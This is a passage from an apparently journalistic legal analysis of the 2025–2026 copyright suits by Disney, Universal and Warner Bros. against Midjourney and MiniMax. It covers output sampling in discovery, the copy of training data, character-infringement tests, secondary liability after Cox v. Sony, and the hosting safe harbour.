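The true share is therefore probably between 27.2% and 32.8%, which for 20 million prompts means between 5.4 and 6.6 million infringing pictures. The formula for the margin doesn't include the total number of prompts, so a sample of the same size would measure the share just as well among 200 million.

Suppose the studios' lawyers present 20 infringing pictures they chose. They might have tried 25 prompts to get them, a success rate of 80%, or 20,000 prompts, a rate of 0.1%. The pictures would look the same either way, so no one could calculate the rate from them alone.

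The number of attempts would show only how often the lawyers got copies when they tried, and most subscribers presumably have other aims. Richlin's answer therefore deals with how often customers get the studios' characters, while Tushnet wants to know how easily someone who is trying can get one.

### How the real sample works

In August 2026, Richlin issued two orders approving the sampling rules that both sides had agreed to. One order covers pictures that subscribers made in "stealth mode", a private setting, and the other covers everything else. The lawyer Kelly Twigger goes through the rules in detail in *When Gen AI Outputs are the Evidence*, an episode of a podcast on electronic evidence.

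Midjourney stores each prompt and its results as a "job". For each character or group of characters, the parties agreed on a list of keywords, and Midjourney then has to draw a sample as follows:

1. It searches its database for jobs that match the keywords.
2. It removes repeated entries for the same job. Two jobs with identical prompts both stay, because the same words can produce different pictures.
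3. It runs each job's identification number through SHA-256, a standard formula that turns any input into a long, random-looking number. The same input always gives the same result.
4. It sorts the jobs by those results and hands over the 385 with the lowest.

The formula in the invented example gives the sample size. For a margin of error of 5 percentage points in the worst case, where half the pictures show the character, the size is 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² = 384.2, which rounds up to 385. If a search finds fewer than 385 jobs, Midjourney produces them all.

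SHA-256 mixes the jobs up about as well as a shuffle would, but anyone can repeat the process and get the same order. Midjourney must also give the studios a list of every matching job number with its SHA-256 result. The studios can use the list to check that they received the right 385 jobs and to see the total number of matching jobs, which they need to turn a percentage into a count.

This kind of check is unusual. In the copyright suits against OpenAI, the plaintiffs won access to 20 million ChatGPT conversations but got no comparable way to check how OpenAI had chosen them, as Twigger notes in ACEDS's *Disney v. Midjourney* (2026). The check is incomplete, though, because the studios will notice that Midjourney's search missed a job only if they already know the job exists, which is unlikely for pictures made in stealth mode. For those, they depend mainly on Midjourney's signed certificate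 that it followed the method.

The sample also provides some of the information that Tushnet fears the ruling hides. Each job's record includes its date, the number of any earlier job it developed from, and whether Midjourney's systems moderated or flagged it. An expert could use these records to see how many rounds subscribers needed to get a character and how often a filter was triggered. The studios say Midjourney refused for about two months in 2025 to turn some pictures of their characters into video, then lifted the block. The records might show how well that filter worked.

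Because the sample starts from keywords, it will probably miss the studios' most striking examples, in which a prompt such as "screencap" produced Spider-Man without naming him. It also can't show how common the characters are across the whole service. Midjourney says its users have made more than a billion images, the vast majority of them unrelated to the studios' works.

A character that rarely appears in its own sample is harder to count. If only eight of 385 jobs show it, the share in the sample is about 2%, but the true share could plausibly be between 1% and 4%. Across ten million jobs, that is 100,000 to 400,000 pictures. Twigger illustrates this point with a much wider range, 35% to 97%, but that range comes from a different calculation, a test of how many relevant documents a search had found.

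The two sides also disagree about what they will be counting. They agreed that experts may use a sample to estimate how many prompts produced pictures of a character, and that neither side will call the sample unrepresentative. Midjourney can still argue that any particular picture does not infringe, for instance because it is a parody. Pictures and their uses vary so much that the studios may have to litigate each alleged infringement separately, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*. The sample therefore cannot establish how many pictures infringe, which the invented figure of 30% assumes is already known.

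### A copy of the training data

On 29 September 2026 Richlin approved another agreement between the parties, which gives the studios the evidence they lacked when they sued. Midjourney must copy all the images and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into online storage controlled by the studios' outside lawyers and experts. The copy includes captions and other accompanying data, according to *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), a report on PayAuthors, a site that follows AI copyright cases.

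Midjourney must also supply an inventory and a sworn statement from a named employee or other representative that it left nothing out. The studios can question that person under oath. The two sides share the cost of copying and storage.

The agreement resulted from Midjourney's decision in November 2025 to use a rule that lets a party answer written questions by handing over records in which the other side can find the answers. Midjourney therefore does not have to list the films it used, and the studios have to search for them among what Midjourney describes as billions of images.

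Captions and file names will identify only some of the film stills, so the experts will also have to compare the pictures themselves. The copy must include any "embedding vectors" that Midjourney has kept. These are lists of numbers that summarise each picture. Similar pictures have similar numbers, so the vectors could make the search much faster.

The data could settle several points on which the studios have had to rely on inference:

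- **Which works Midjourney copied.** A matching frame in the data would be far better evidence than the indirect signs that published extraction studies look for.
- **Where a character came from.** The experts can count how many pictures captioned "Darth Vader" are film frames and how many are toys, costumes or fan art. They can also check whether Midjourney trained its video model on whole films, trailers or short clips.
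- **How often it copied.** Separate datasets would support the studios' inference that each major version involved new copying, while one collection reused for years would weaken it.
- **Whether it carried on after Disney complained.** Disney films in a dataset collected after the company's letter of November 2024 would be strong evidence of wilfulness.

The evidence could also help Midjourney. If the experts find no film footage, or only a few publicity stills among billions of pictures, the studios' training claim would look much smaller, although Midjourney would still need to explain its outputs.

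The copy will not cover the first three versions. If Midjourney took part of its system from another company, the copy will also exclude the data that company used. The agreement covers training data but not the weights, so it does not by itself allow the experts to test what a model has memorised.

The artists suing Midjourney in San Francisco have had less success with a similar request. In June 2025 a magistrate judge there limited them to the datasets Midjourney had obtained from LAION, finding that producing more would be disproportionate, according to Bloomberg Law's *Midjourney May Withhold Some Datasets Used to Train AI* (2025). That September a San Francisco judge upheld a limit of this kind, reasoning that courts regularly impose one when a request goes beyond the complaint, according to Mealey's *Judge Affirms Limits On Dataset Discovery In AI Copyright Fight* (2025). The studios'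 copy does not help the artists directly, because only the studios' outside lawyers and experts control it. The public will learn what it contains only if the parties describe it in court filings or at trial.

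## When is a generated picture an infringing copy of a film character?

Whether a particular picture of Darth Vader infringes depends on what it takes from Disney's work, so even a full copy of Midjourney's training data would not settle the question. Most of the studios' exhibits show a character in a scene that no film contains. The studios therefore rely on a rule that protects a character separately from the frames it appears in. The Copyright Act does not list characters as protected works, so American judges developed the rule, largely in cases about comics and films.

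### The Batmobile test

The version that applies in California comes from a case about cars. Mark Towle built replicas of the Batmobile from the 1966 television series and the 1989 film and sold them for about $90,000 each. DC Comics, Batman's publisher, sued him and won. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind judges in California, upheld the result in an opinion by Judge Sandra Ikuta (2015), in *DC Comics v. Towle*. She drew three requirements from earlier cases, and Darth Vader meets them easily:

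1. **The character has physical as well as conceptual qualities.** A figure who exists only in prose may not. Vader has a body, a costume and a voice.
2. **People can recognise the character as the same one wherever it appears.** Its traits must be consistent, though its looks can change. Vader is always the masked commander with the mechanical breathing. When Luke Skywalker removes Vader's helmet in *Return of the Jedi*, the new look is closer to what Ikuta called a costume change, like James Bond swapping swimming trunks for a tuxedo.
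3. **The character is especially distinctive.** A magician in ordinary magician's clothes is not. A knight in black armour would probably fail too, but Vader's helmet, mask, chest panel and cape together make up a particular design.

The requirements exclude some characters. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that Eleanor, the Mustang in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, is not a protected character. A "lightly sketched" character, such as someone who is on screen for a minute and does little, may not qualify either. Protection also expires. The Mickey Mouse of the 1928 short *Steamboat Willie* became free for anyone to use in the United States in January 2024, but later versions did not.

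Towle also argued that the cars he copied were designed by DC's licensees for television and film and matched no drawing in the comics. Ikuta rejected this because copying a licensed version also copies whatever that version took from the original. Training on photographs of licensed Vader toys would therefore do little to excuse Midjourney's pictures, since the toys' design comes from Disney's character.

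### How similar is too similar?

Towle admitted copying the Batmobile, so the judges didn't have to decide how similar his cars were to it. Generator companies will seldom admit copying. When they don't, the studios must prove it, and must also prove that a picture takes enough protected expression to be unlawful. The Ninth Circuit used to require less similarity when a plaintiff had strong proof that the defendant had access to the work, but it dropped that rule in 2020, in a case about Led Zeppelin's "Stairway to Heaven". Finding every *Star Wars* film in Midjourney's training data would therefore help the studios prove copying, but it wouldn't reduce the similarity they have to show.

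Judges and juries in the Ninth Circuit use two tests for similarity, and a plaintiff has to pass both. In the extrinsic test, they compare the objective features of the two works, leaving out whatever copyright does not protect. Experts can help with this test, and a judge can end a weak case at this stage. Only the jury applies the intrinsic test. Jurors compare the works as ordinary observers, without expert help, and decide whether the "total concept and feel" is substantially similar.

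The Ninth Circuit's *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026), a case about a tattoo, has put that second step, the intrinsic test, in doubt. The tattoo artist Kat Von D traced Jeffrey Sedlik's photograph of Miles Davis to make a stencil, and her shop advertised the result as "100% exactly the same as the reference". A jury still found that the tattoo was not substantially similar to the photograph. In January 2026 three appeal judges upheld the verdict because precedent gave them little room to overturn a jury's finding on the intrinsic test.

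Two of the three judges added that they would have found infringement without the intrinsic test. Judge Kim Wardlaw wanted to consider dropping the test. She pointed out that jurors are supposed to compare concepts even though the Copyright Act denies protection to any "concept", and that a work's "feel" may come from parts nobody owns. Judge Anthony Johnstone traced the phrase "concept and feel" to a 1970 case about greeting cards, where the judges had used it more narrowly, for an original combination of words, lettering and drawings that were not protected individually. He also noted that the Ninth Circuit had never overturned a jury's finding of no infringement under the intrinsic test.

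On 9 June 2026, an order by Chief Judge Murguia (2026) vacated that opinion in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* and granted a rehearing before a larger panel. At the argument in late September, Sedlik's lawyer urged the judges to end the intrinsic test, according to Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*. No ruling had been reported by 6 December 2026. Until the judges rule, both steps still apply to the studios' cases.

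The Motion Picture Association, a trade body whose members include Disney, Universal and Warner Bros., wants to keep the test. Its *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2026) proposed only that jurors compare the works' overall "artistic effect" or "artistic impression" and leave out "concepts". The association's members are often defendants too, as it told the court, and a plaintiff who must pass two tests is easier to beat. The filter in the extrinsic test has also helped them. In January 2026, Paramount defeated a claim that *Top Gun: Maverick* had copied the magazine article behind the original film, a ruling discussed in JD Supra's *Top Gun and all that jazz*.

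Abolishing the intrinsic test would both help and hurt the studios suing Midjourney. It would remove the risk that a jury feels a near-perfect image of Darth Vader is different enough not to infringe. But it would also take away their best argument about images that resemble a character more loosely, with the same feel but few matching details.

### The MiniMax ruling of May 2026

Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. was the first judge to consider whether the studios' claims against a generator are legally adequate. In April 2026, MiniMax's two related companies asked him to dismiss the case. He refused on 22 May, a week before the hearing date given in AI Law Wiki's *News Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026* (2026). He also rejected the companies' objection to being sued in America. They raised two other main points.

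The defendants argued that the studios had not shown valid, registered copyrights in the characters themselves, separate from the films. According to Loeb & Loeb, the judge relied on the Batmobile case, in which the court held that copyright in a work extends to its sufficiently distinctive elements. He found that the complaint identified dozens of well-known characters who met that standard. On this view, a studio that has registered *The Empire Strikes Back* does not need a separate registration for Darth Vader. The judge did not have to assess each character individually, so a claim over a minor one could still fail.

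The companies also argued that the infringement theory was inadequate for both training and outputs. Judge Blumenfeld held that sample pictures and clips made by the studios' lawyers plausibly showed that Hailuo "readily produces infringing images when prompted". Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss* (2026) noted that his order reprinted one of them, a picture of R2-D2 and C-3PO from *Star Wars*. The training claim also survived, although the studios had not seen MiniMax's data. They had alleged that MiniMax trained on their content and then used the same characters to advertise Hailuo, and the judge thought this was enough for a claim of inducement too.

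He used strong language for a ruling on a motion to dismiss, writing that the studios "plausibly allege" infringement that was "widespread" and "intentional", according to MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026). But he did not find that any particular clip infringes or that MiniMax trained on any film. Fair use was not among the grounds for dismissal. Judge Kronstadt, who has the Midjourney case in the same court, does not have to follow the ruling.

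### From a named character to a borrowed style

If the prompt "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX" produces an image of Yoda as he appears in the films, similarity is hard to dispute. The image can infringe even though it is newly generated, and direct infringement doesn't require that anyone at the company meant to copy. The company would have to argue that the user is responsible or that the use is fair.

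Leaving the character's name out of the prompt does not help the company much. "Yellow 3d cartoon character with goggles and overalls" describes an idea that anyone may draw, so a generator that returned a new yellow creature would not infringe. But if it returns a Minion, the capsule-shaped body and thick goggle strap came from the model. The studios allege that MiniMax's outputs likewise contain costumes, accessories and backgrounds that the prompt never mentioned. A user who typed only a description is also harder to blame for the copy.

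A copyist can change quite a lot and still infringe. In 1977 the Ninth Circuit upheld a verdict that McDonald's had copied H.R. Pufnstuf, a character in a children's television show, for its Mayor McCheese, although the two differed in clothing, colours, features and mannerisms. The judges relied on the phrase "total concept and feel", which is now under review, so the rehearing could make that precedent less useful to the studios.

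Putting a character in a new pose or setting is not a defence either. No film shows Darth Vader and Yoda having a drink together, but a picture of that scene can still infringe, because the owner of a work also controls adaptations of it. Towle's cars infringed even though they did not reproduce any particular comic-book drawing. It is harder to decide whether a picture shows enough of the character. A still cannot show Vader's breathing or voice, but his appearance alone is enough for a judge to compare. James Bond is much harder to copy in a still, because his face changes with the actor and courts protect him mainly for his behaviour, such as his cold-bloodedness and his way of ordering a martini. A picture of an unknown man in a dinner jacket may show no more than a stock spy. A video clip can show the behaviour as well. In 1995 a Los Angeles judge blocked a Honda commercial in which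 a suave driver escaped a villain who attacked from a helicopter, even though the commercial never named Bond.

Some disputes concern a scene more than a character. Alcon's suit against Tesla is over a picture from a Tesla launch event, which shows a man in a long coat looking out over a ruined city in orange light. Alcon says the picture comes from *Blade Runner 2049*. Tesla argued that the two images were not similar enough and that its use was fair anyway. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Alcon Entertainment LLC v. Tesla Inc* (2026), the judge let the case continue and found it plausible that someone had copied the film image directly. Copyright doesn't protect ruined cities or orange light in general, so Alcon will probably need to show that Tesla copied the film's particular arrangement of them.

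A picture of a very recognisable character may be lawful if it is a parody, because a parody only works if people recognise its target. In 1978 Disney won a case against the makers of underground comics that showed its characters taking drugs and having casual sex. The Supreme Court gave parodists more room in 1994, when it held in a case about a rap version of "Oh, Pretty Woman" that a commercial parody can be fair use. The parody must comment on the original. A picture of Vader as a hopeless middle manager, made to mock the solemnity of *Star Wars*, therefore has a decent claim to fair use, while a picture of him holding a cup of coffee in a café's advertisement has almost none.

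Copying only a style does not infringe, because copyright protects an artist's expression in a particular work, and a manner of drawing that runs through many works is too general to own. In the studios' exhibit with the prompt "Pixar", Midjourney returned Sulley, a monster with a specific design. If it had returned a new monster with big eyes, soft fur and warm lighting, Disney would have had little to complain about, even if the picture looked very much like a Pixar film.

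Style can be hard to separate from protected expression when a picture copies both the style and the details of another. In 1987 a New York judge held that the poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* infringed Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover of the world as seen from Ninth Avenue. Anyone may draw a city block with the rest of the world squeezed in behind it, but the poster also copied details of Steinberg's buildings, and the judge treated style as part of his expression. A jury told to compare "total concept and feel" might go further and find for the studios over a new monster that merely looks like Pixar's work. That is a good reason to change the instruction, but the Motion Picture Association's proposed wording would not obviously prevent such a verdict, since "artistic impression" is nearly as vague as "feel".

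### Who asked, and why

Fair use depends on how a picture is used, so the same picture can be lawful for one person and infringing for another. A teacher who generates Vader for a lesson on film villains, or a critic who does so for a review, has a better defence than someone who prints him on T-shirts. The Sedlik jury found that some of Kat Von D's social media posts were fair use even though they showed the whole photograph beside her as she worked.

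Midjourney would like its users' legitimate purposes to count in its favor, but it sells pictures by subscription and does not know why anyone wants one. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that the Andy Warhol Foundation's licensing of Warhol's portrait of Prince to a magazine had much the same purpose as the photograph it was based on, and that this counted against fair use. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* suggests that the ruling could also count against Midjourney's outputs if they compete in the same markets as the studios' work. Midjourney would probably answer that the pictures result from its users' independent choices.

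In its October 2025 response to the Warner Bros. suit, Midjourney also argued that the studios themselves contributed to one or more of the pictures. This defence has some force because a studio cannot infringe its own copyright, so Midjourney can argue that Warner consented to a picture of Batman that its own lawyers prompted. Copyright owners usually reply that testing a product is different from licensing it, and American courts have often accepted copies obtained by an owner's investigators as evidence.

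The better objection is that such a picture may show little about ordinary use, which bears on fair use and market harm. Judge Blumenfeld's phrase was "when prompted", and the prompt can come from a lawyer who types "Darth Vader" to get Darth Vader. The sample of subscribers' pictures in the Midjourney case should be far better evidence of ordinary use.

### Ultraman in China

Chinese courts had decided two cases about AI-generated pictures of a character before Disney sued any AI company. Both concerned Ultraman, the giant silver-and-red hero of a Japanese television series, and the plaintiff was a Shanghai company with the Chinese rights to him.

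In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against the operator of a website that generated pictures using another company's AI model. When asked for Ultraman, the site had produced pictures of him. The court treated his design as a work of art in its own right, so it did not need a test like the Batmobile one, and held that the pictures had copied and adapted the design. It found that the operator had not taken reasonable care, because the site had no complaints channel, did not warn users about infringement and did not label its pictures as AI-made. On that basis it awarded 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. It did not rule on training, because the operator had not trained the model.

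In the Hangzhou case, a platform let users upload pictures of Ultraman and train small add-ons to a model, which other people could then use to draw him. The Hangzhou Internet Court held the platform liable for assisting infringement and awarded 30,000 yuan, and an appeal court upheld the decision in December 2024. The judges considered how famous Ultraman is, how the platform made money and what it could have done to prevent the copying.

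Both awards therefore depended on the company's carelessness. In American law, a company that makes an infringing copy can be held liable without proof that it was careless, which is why the studios press so hard for courts to treat Midjourney, rather than its subscribers, as the maker of the picture.

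## Who is responsible for an infringing picture, the company or the user?

When a Midjourney subscriber types "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX" and gets a picture of Yoda, a court has to decide whether the company or the subscriber copied the character. The studios mainly claim that Midjourney did, because its servers make, store and display the picture. In case that claim fails, they also argue that the subscriber copied Yoda and that Midjourney is liable for it. The Supreme Court made this second claim much harder to win when it decided *Cox v. Sony* on 25 March 2026.

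In its answer to the studios' complaint, Midjourney (2025) called its platform "an instrument for user expression" that makes images only at its users' direction, often after long experimentation. That description fits an artist who refines a picture over fifty rounds, but it fits the studios' exhibits poorly, since one of their prompts was the single word "Pixar".

### Machines that copy on command

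American judges use the volitional-conduct test to decide who made an automatic copy. It comes from a 1995 case in which a Scientology organisation sued the internet provider Netcom over church writings that a former minister had posted to a discussion group. Netcom's computers automatically copied every post. The judge held that direct infringement requires "some element of volition or causation", which is missing when someone else merely uses the defendant's system to make a copy. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit, ruling for Giganews, another host of discussion groups, explained that "volition" here refers to causation. The defendant must have directly caused the copy, whether or not it intended to.

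Companies that record television for their customers have done well under this test. Disney and Universal were among the companies that sued Cablevision for letting subscribers record programmes onto its servers instead of a box at home. In 2008 a federal appeals court in New York held that the customer who pressed the button made the copy, much like someone using a photocopier in a shop. The Ninth Circuit went further in 2013, in a case about a Dish Network recorder that saved every prime-time programme on the four main networks each night once the customer had switched the feature on. Dish chose the channels and decided how long the recordings lasted, but the judges still thought the customer was probably the one copying.

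Companies have lost when they did more to supply the material. Aereo gave each subscriber a tiny antenna for watching broadcast television over the internet, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that Aereo itself performed the programmes, largely because it closely resembled a cable company. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented and defended the volitional-conduct test, but his reasoning could hurt Midjourney. He wrote that a copy shop's customers decide what to copy, whereas video-on-demand services also respond automatically to users but "choose the content". In 2019 the Ninth Circuit cleared the property website Zillow of direct infringement over photographs that arrived automatically with listings, but left it liable for thousands that its own staff had selected and tagged for a searchable gallery.

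With an image generator, responsibility doesn't fall clearly on either the company or the user. Cablevision's customers picked a particular programme and the machine copied it, whereas a Midjourney subscriber types a few words and the model adds details such as Darth Vader's mask and chest panel. Midjourney also chose the training pictures, but it chose billions at once and never picked out Vader for a particular customer.

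A judge could reasonably distinguish prompts that name a character from prompts that don't. *Dish* is a serious obstacle for the studios when a user types "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX", because the user chose Yoda. But a user who types "screencap" and gets Spider-Man didn't choose the character, and it would be odd to say that user caused the copy. The prompts that name no character are therefore the studios' best evidence for direct infringement by the company.

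The question remains open in California. Nanonoble, one of the companies behind the Hailuo generator, argued that it had not infringed directly, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *In MiniMax suit, Nanoble moves to dismiss Disney's copyright claims* (2026). In May 2026, Judge Blumenfeld found the direct claim plausible enough to continue but did not decide it. In London, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held Stability AI, rather than its users, responsible for the Getty watermarks, though under trade mark law.

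### From the video recorder to Cox

If the subscriber makes the copy, the company's responsibility depends on the rules of secondary liability. The Copyright Act does not spell out these rules, so judges have developed them, and Hollywood studios brought two of the main cases.

Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976 over the Betamax video recorder, in the same Los Angeles federal court that now has the Midjourney case. They argued that Sony was selling a machine for copying their films and programmes. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. Most owners recorded programmes to watch later, which the Court held was fair use. It also held that a company is not liable for selling a product "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", even if it knows that some buyers will infringe.

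Studios and record companies did better in 2005 against Grokster and StreamCast, which gave away software for swapping files. The software had lawful uses too, but Grokster and StreamCast had courted former users of Napster, a file-swapping service that courts had stopped. They had made no attempt to filter out copyrighted files, and their advertising income grew with use. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a company which promotes its product as a tool for infringement is liable when users infringe with it. It added that a failure to filter would not be enough to make a company liable without other evidence of intent.

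Lower courts meanwhile applied a broader rule, under which a company could be liable if it knew of infringement and materially contributed to it. In the Ninth Circuit's version, an online service was liable if it knew that specific infringing material was on its system and failed to take "simple measures" to prevent further damage. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney while this rule was still in force, which helps to explain why their letters and the missing filters take up so much of the complaint.

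*Cox* ended that approach. Record companies had sent the internet provider Cox notice after notice about subscribers who were sharing music illegally, and Cox kept many of them connected. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion in 2019. All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, as SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* records, and Justice Clarence Thomas wrote the main opinion. The U.S. Supreme Court said that it was "loath to expand" secondary liability beyond its earlier decisions. To win a contributory claim against the provider of a service, a copyright owner must now show that a user infringed and that the provider intended its service to be used that way. It can prove that intent in only two ways:

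1. The provider induced the infringement, meaning that it actively encouraged it through specific acts, as Grokster did.
2. The provider tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

A company is no longer liable for its customers' infringement merely because it knows they infringe and keeps serving them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but would have kept the material-contribution test, according to the American Intellectual Property Law Association's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

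The justices did not rule on vicarious liability. The appeals court had found that Cox did not profit directly from its subscribers' infringement, and the Supreme Court had declined to review that point, as Techdirt's *With Cox V. Sony The Supreme Court Provides Yet Another Internet-Protecting Decision* (2026) explains. Techdirt, a technology blog that welcomed the ruling, argues that broad secondary liability discourages companies from offering useful services because they can be sued over one customer's wrongdoing. That argument is stronger for a broadband provider, which might have to cut off a whole household, than for a company whose own system generates the picture.

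### What judges have done with Cox since March

The law firm Sterne Kessler expects the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony Music* to restrict secondary claims against generative AI companies, since their products usually have many lawful uses (*Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music*). Early results in the ChatGPT cases fit that forecast. By August 2026, the publisher Ziff Davis had dropped its contributory claim against OpenAI, and Judge Stein had refused to let the New York Times and the Daily News add new contributory theories against Microsoft, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies news plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

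Other plaintiffs have overcome *Cox* by making specific claims. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* describes a case in which book authors sued Nvidia over scripts in its software for building language models. The scripts allegedly found and downloaded The Pile, a dataset containing the plaintiffs' books, and prepared it for training. Nvidia compared its software to Cox's internet service, but the judge looked at the scripts rather than the software as a whole and let the claim continue. A photographer's claim that Twitter had ignored notices also survived, which shows that judges are not yet applying the decision uniformly.

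The Nvidia approach would help the studios only if they could find a part of Midjourney's service with no real purpose except copying. A general image generator has no obvious part like that, and Midjourney says the vast majority of its users' pictures have nothing to do with the studios. The studios' contributory infringement claim therefore probably depends on inducement.

### Midjourney's motion and the studios' reply

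On 21 July 2026 Midjourney asked Judge Kronstadt for judgment on the contributory claim, a request much like a motion to dismiss but made after the defendant has answered the complaint. OpenAI had already used the same strategy successfully, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment*. MLex reports that Midjourney argued that a service is not liable merely because some users exploit it, and that the studios had not alleged that Midjourney affirmatively encouraged infringement.

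Midjourney also argued that there was no evidence it had displayed copyrighted material, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). But the company admits in its answer to the complaint that images its users make may appear in the searchable Explore gallery.

The studios replied in August that Midjourney was misreading *Cox*, which still allows claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. They said their complaints were "replete with allegations" of such intent and that the motion did not address vicarious liability, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). Midjourney answered on 25 August that the studios relied on conclusory statements and the conduct of third parties, which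 fell short of the "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement that the precedents require, according to MLex. The third parties presumably include the Reddit users whose posts the studios reprinted.

The motion was still pending in mid-October, according to PayAuthors, and no report of a ruling had appeared by 6 December 2026.

Midjourney has the stronger argument about marketing. In its 2025 answer, the company noted that Disney and Universal gave no examples of the promotion they complained about. The Explore page lets visitors copy a prompt that produced Iron Man, but it also lets them copy every other prompt, so it encourages use of the service more clearly than it encourages infringement. A judge might still find the allegations sufficient at this early stage, because Midjourney chose to make the page searchable and a search can return a screenful of Iron Man pictures.

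MiniMax, by contrast, used the characters in its advertising and ran "paid partnerships" with Instagram users to show what Hailuo could do with them. According to Loeb & Loeb, Judge Blumenfeld held that this targeted advertising was an affirmative step to induce infringement, so the contributory claim could go forward. Nanonoble had relied on *Cox* in its motion and lost. But the ruling gives the studios little help against companies that don't advertise with their characters.

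### Knowledge, filters and marketing

The same fact about Midjourney can decide one claim and be irrelevant to another.

| | Direct infringement | Contributory infringement after *Cox* | Vicarious liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company knew about the copying | Unnecessary, but can raise damages | Not enough by itself | Unnecessary |
| The company blocks nudity but not Darth Vader | Does not decide who made the copy | Supports other evidence of intent | Suggests that the company can control its outputs |
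| The company advertises with the characters | Unnecessary | Can prove inducement | Suggests that the characters attract customers |
| The user's own purpose was lawful | Does not settle the company's own defence | Defeats the claim for that picture | Defeats the claim for that picture |

A company can be secondarily liable only if somebody else has infringed, so if a subscriber's parody of Vader is fair use, Midjourney is not secondarily liable for it. The lawyer Randall McCarthy goes further in Bloomberg Government, arguing that an output may only be raw material: "It's never been the law that you're guilty of infringement before you're done painting". That is too broad, since the right to reproduce a work has no exception for unfinished copies, but a user's plans for the picture can matter to fair use.

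For the same reason, the studios' secondary liability claims are safer if they rely on pictures that ordinary subscribers made rather than pictures that the studios' own lawyers prompted.

Vicarious liability survives *Cox* and requires neither knowledge nor intent, so it is the studios' better fallback. The studios' case looks promising on one of its two elements, the right and ability to control the infringement. Midjourney admits that it has "the right and ability to moderate user prompts" and that it has no measures specific to the studios' works, though it denies that it needs any.

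The studios must also show that Midjourney profits directly from the infringement. In the Giganews case, the owner of the photographs lost on this point because it could not show that customers had come for its pictures. Cox's subscribers paid for internet access whether they infringed or not. Midjourney can make the same argument about its monthly plans, but the more expensive ones include more generations, so a customer who makes hundreds of pictures of Yoda may have to buy a bigger plan. Subscribers' prompts might show whether that happens.

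### The hosting safe harbour

In its answer, Midjourney also relies on section 512 of the Copyright Act, which protects online services from damages for infringing material stored "at the direction of a user". Congress passed it in 1998 for companies that host other people's files. To keep this protection, a service must promptly remove infringing material once it knows about the material or receives a proper notice, and must have a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers. It loses protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

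Midjourney complains that the studios never sent it the web addresses of particular pictures. A proper notice must help the service find the material, so Disney's letter with sample pictures of the Simpsons and Buzz Lightyear may not have qualified. In 2011, a court ruled that MP3tunes, an online music locker, kept its protection from liability except for songs that the record company had listed in notices and MP3tunes had not removed.

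The bigger obstacle for Midjourney is that a generator does more than store files. The Ninth Circuit has read section 512's safe harbour broadly enough to cover a video site that automatically converted uploads into other formats, but users had supplied those videos. The safe harbour might similarly cover storage of a film still that a Midjourney subscriber uploads as part of a request. It is much less likely to cover a picture of Yoda that the company's model has made, and it cannot cover the copies that Midjourney made for training, because no user asked for those. Whether it covers later display in the gallery is less clear.

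### What the terms of service achieve

Midjourney's terms forbid users to infringe and let it terminate the accounts of repeat infringers. The studios never agreed to those terms as rights-holders, so the terms cannot take away their right to sue the company. The terms can shift the cost of a lawsuit from Midjourney to a subscriber, but a person on a $10 plan probably could not pay for a lawsuit brought by a Hollywood studio.

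The terms of service are more useful as evidence. Telling customers not to infringe helps a company defend against a claim of inducement, because it suggests the company isn't encouraging infringement, although MiniMax's advertisements show how easily a company's conduct can outweigh its terms. The same terms can hurt the company on vicarious liability, because the power to terminate accounts is a form of control. If Midjourney is the direct cause of the copy, it cannot excuse itself by blaming the user.

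### Why the direct claim matters more now

A generator company can now reduce its risk of contributory liability by keeping film characters out of its marketing. Even if it knew that customers generated pictures of Minions every day, ignored the studios' letters and installed no character filter, *Cox* would still protect it unless there was other proof of intent. The studios could hold such a company liable for its outputs only by proving that it profits directly from copying it can control, or that it makes the copies itself. If they prove that it makes the copies itself, they will not need to find out what any subscriber intended, though the company could still plead fair use.

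## Is the trained model itself a copy?

If a model's weights are already a copy of the studios' films, infringement would not depend on a user prompting the model for a picture of Yoda, or on who made that picture. Midjourney would infringe by making the weights, and again whenever it loaded them onto another server. A company that publishes its weights, as Stability AI does, would be distributing copies to everyone who downloads them.

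The answer also affects which country's law applies. A national copyright law generally covers only copying within that country, but a file of weights can cross a border. If the file is a copy, bringing it into a country may infringe there, wherever the model was trained. Getty's copyright case in London came to depend on this argument. It could also help the studios against MiniMax if the company trained Hailuo in China, although they would have to show that the weights, not just the clips it generates, reached the United States.

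### What was left of Getty's case

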